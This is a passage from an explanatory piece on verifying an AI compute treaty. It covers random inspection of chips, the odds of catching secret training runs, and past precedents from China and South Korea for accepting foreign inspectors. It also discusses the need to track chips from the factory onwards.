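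Inspectors can detect a secret run by checking a small share of a site's chips at random. Suppose a company secretly uses 1,600 of the 10,000 chips at a declared site for a run that would break the draft treaty's cap in about a week. Each chip inspectors pick has a 16% chance of having taken part, so if they check 18 chips, their chance of missing the run is 0.84¹⁸, or about 4%. If the company used only 160 chips for ten weeks, inspectors would need to check about 186 to be 95% sure of catching it. The method requires chips whose logs the owner cannot alter, and engineers have not yet shown that such chips could resist a determined government.

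Beijing might refuse inspectors on grounds of secrecy, but it has given way before. For more than a decade, it stopped the American audit regulator from inspecting the accounting firms of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. Beijing agreed to inspections in 2022, and the regulator spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reading audit papers. It found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it reviewed. China accepted foreign inspectors because its companies could have lost their American listings, and a treaty on AI would need a similar penalty for refusing inspections.

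Stronger inspection rights can also expose violations in democracies. After South Korea accepted an agreement that gave international nuclear inspectors wider access, it told them in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000.

Technical checks work best at sites inspectors know about. In the earlier example, human sources exposed only 10% of violations, so the American official was just 72% confident of compliance after a year with none exposed. If inspectors caught 95% of violations at declared sites, where half of all violations would happen, and human sources still exposed 10% elsewhere, the overall chance of exposure would rise to about 53%. A year with no violations exposed would then raise the official's confidence to 83%. But companies planning to cheat would learn to avoid the declared sites. If 90% of violations happened elsewhere, the chance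 of exposure would drop to about 19% and the official's confidence to 74%.

The treaty would therefore have to make undeclared sites hard to build, by tracking chips from the factory onwards. That is possible for future Nvidia chips, because a few companies make them and their governments could demand records. It is harder for chips already in China, including smuggled ones, and for chips that Huawei and other Chinese companies make. Foreign governments would need access to Chinese factories to count the chips made there, and would still depend on intelligence or informants to find undeclared older chips.
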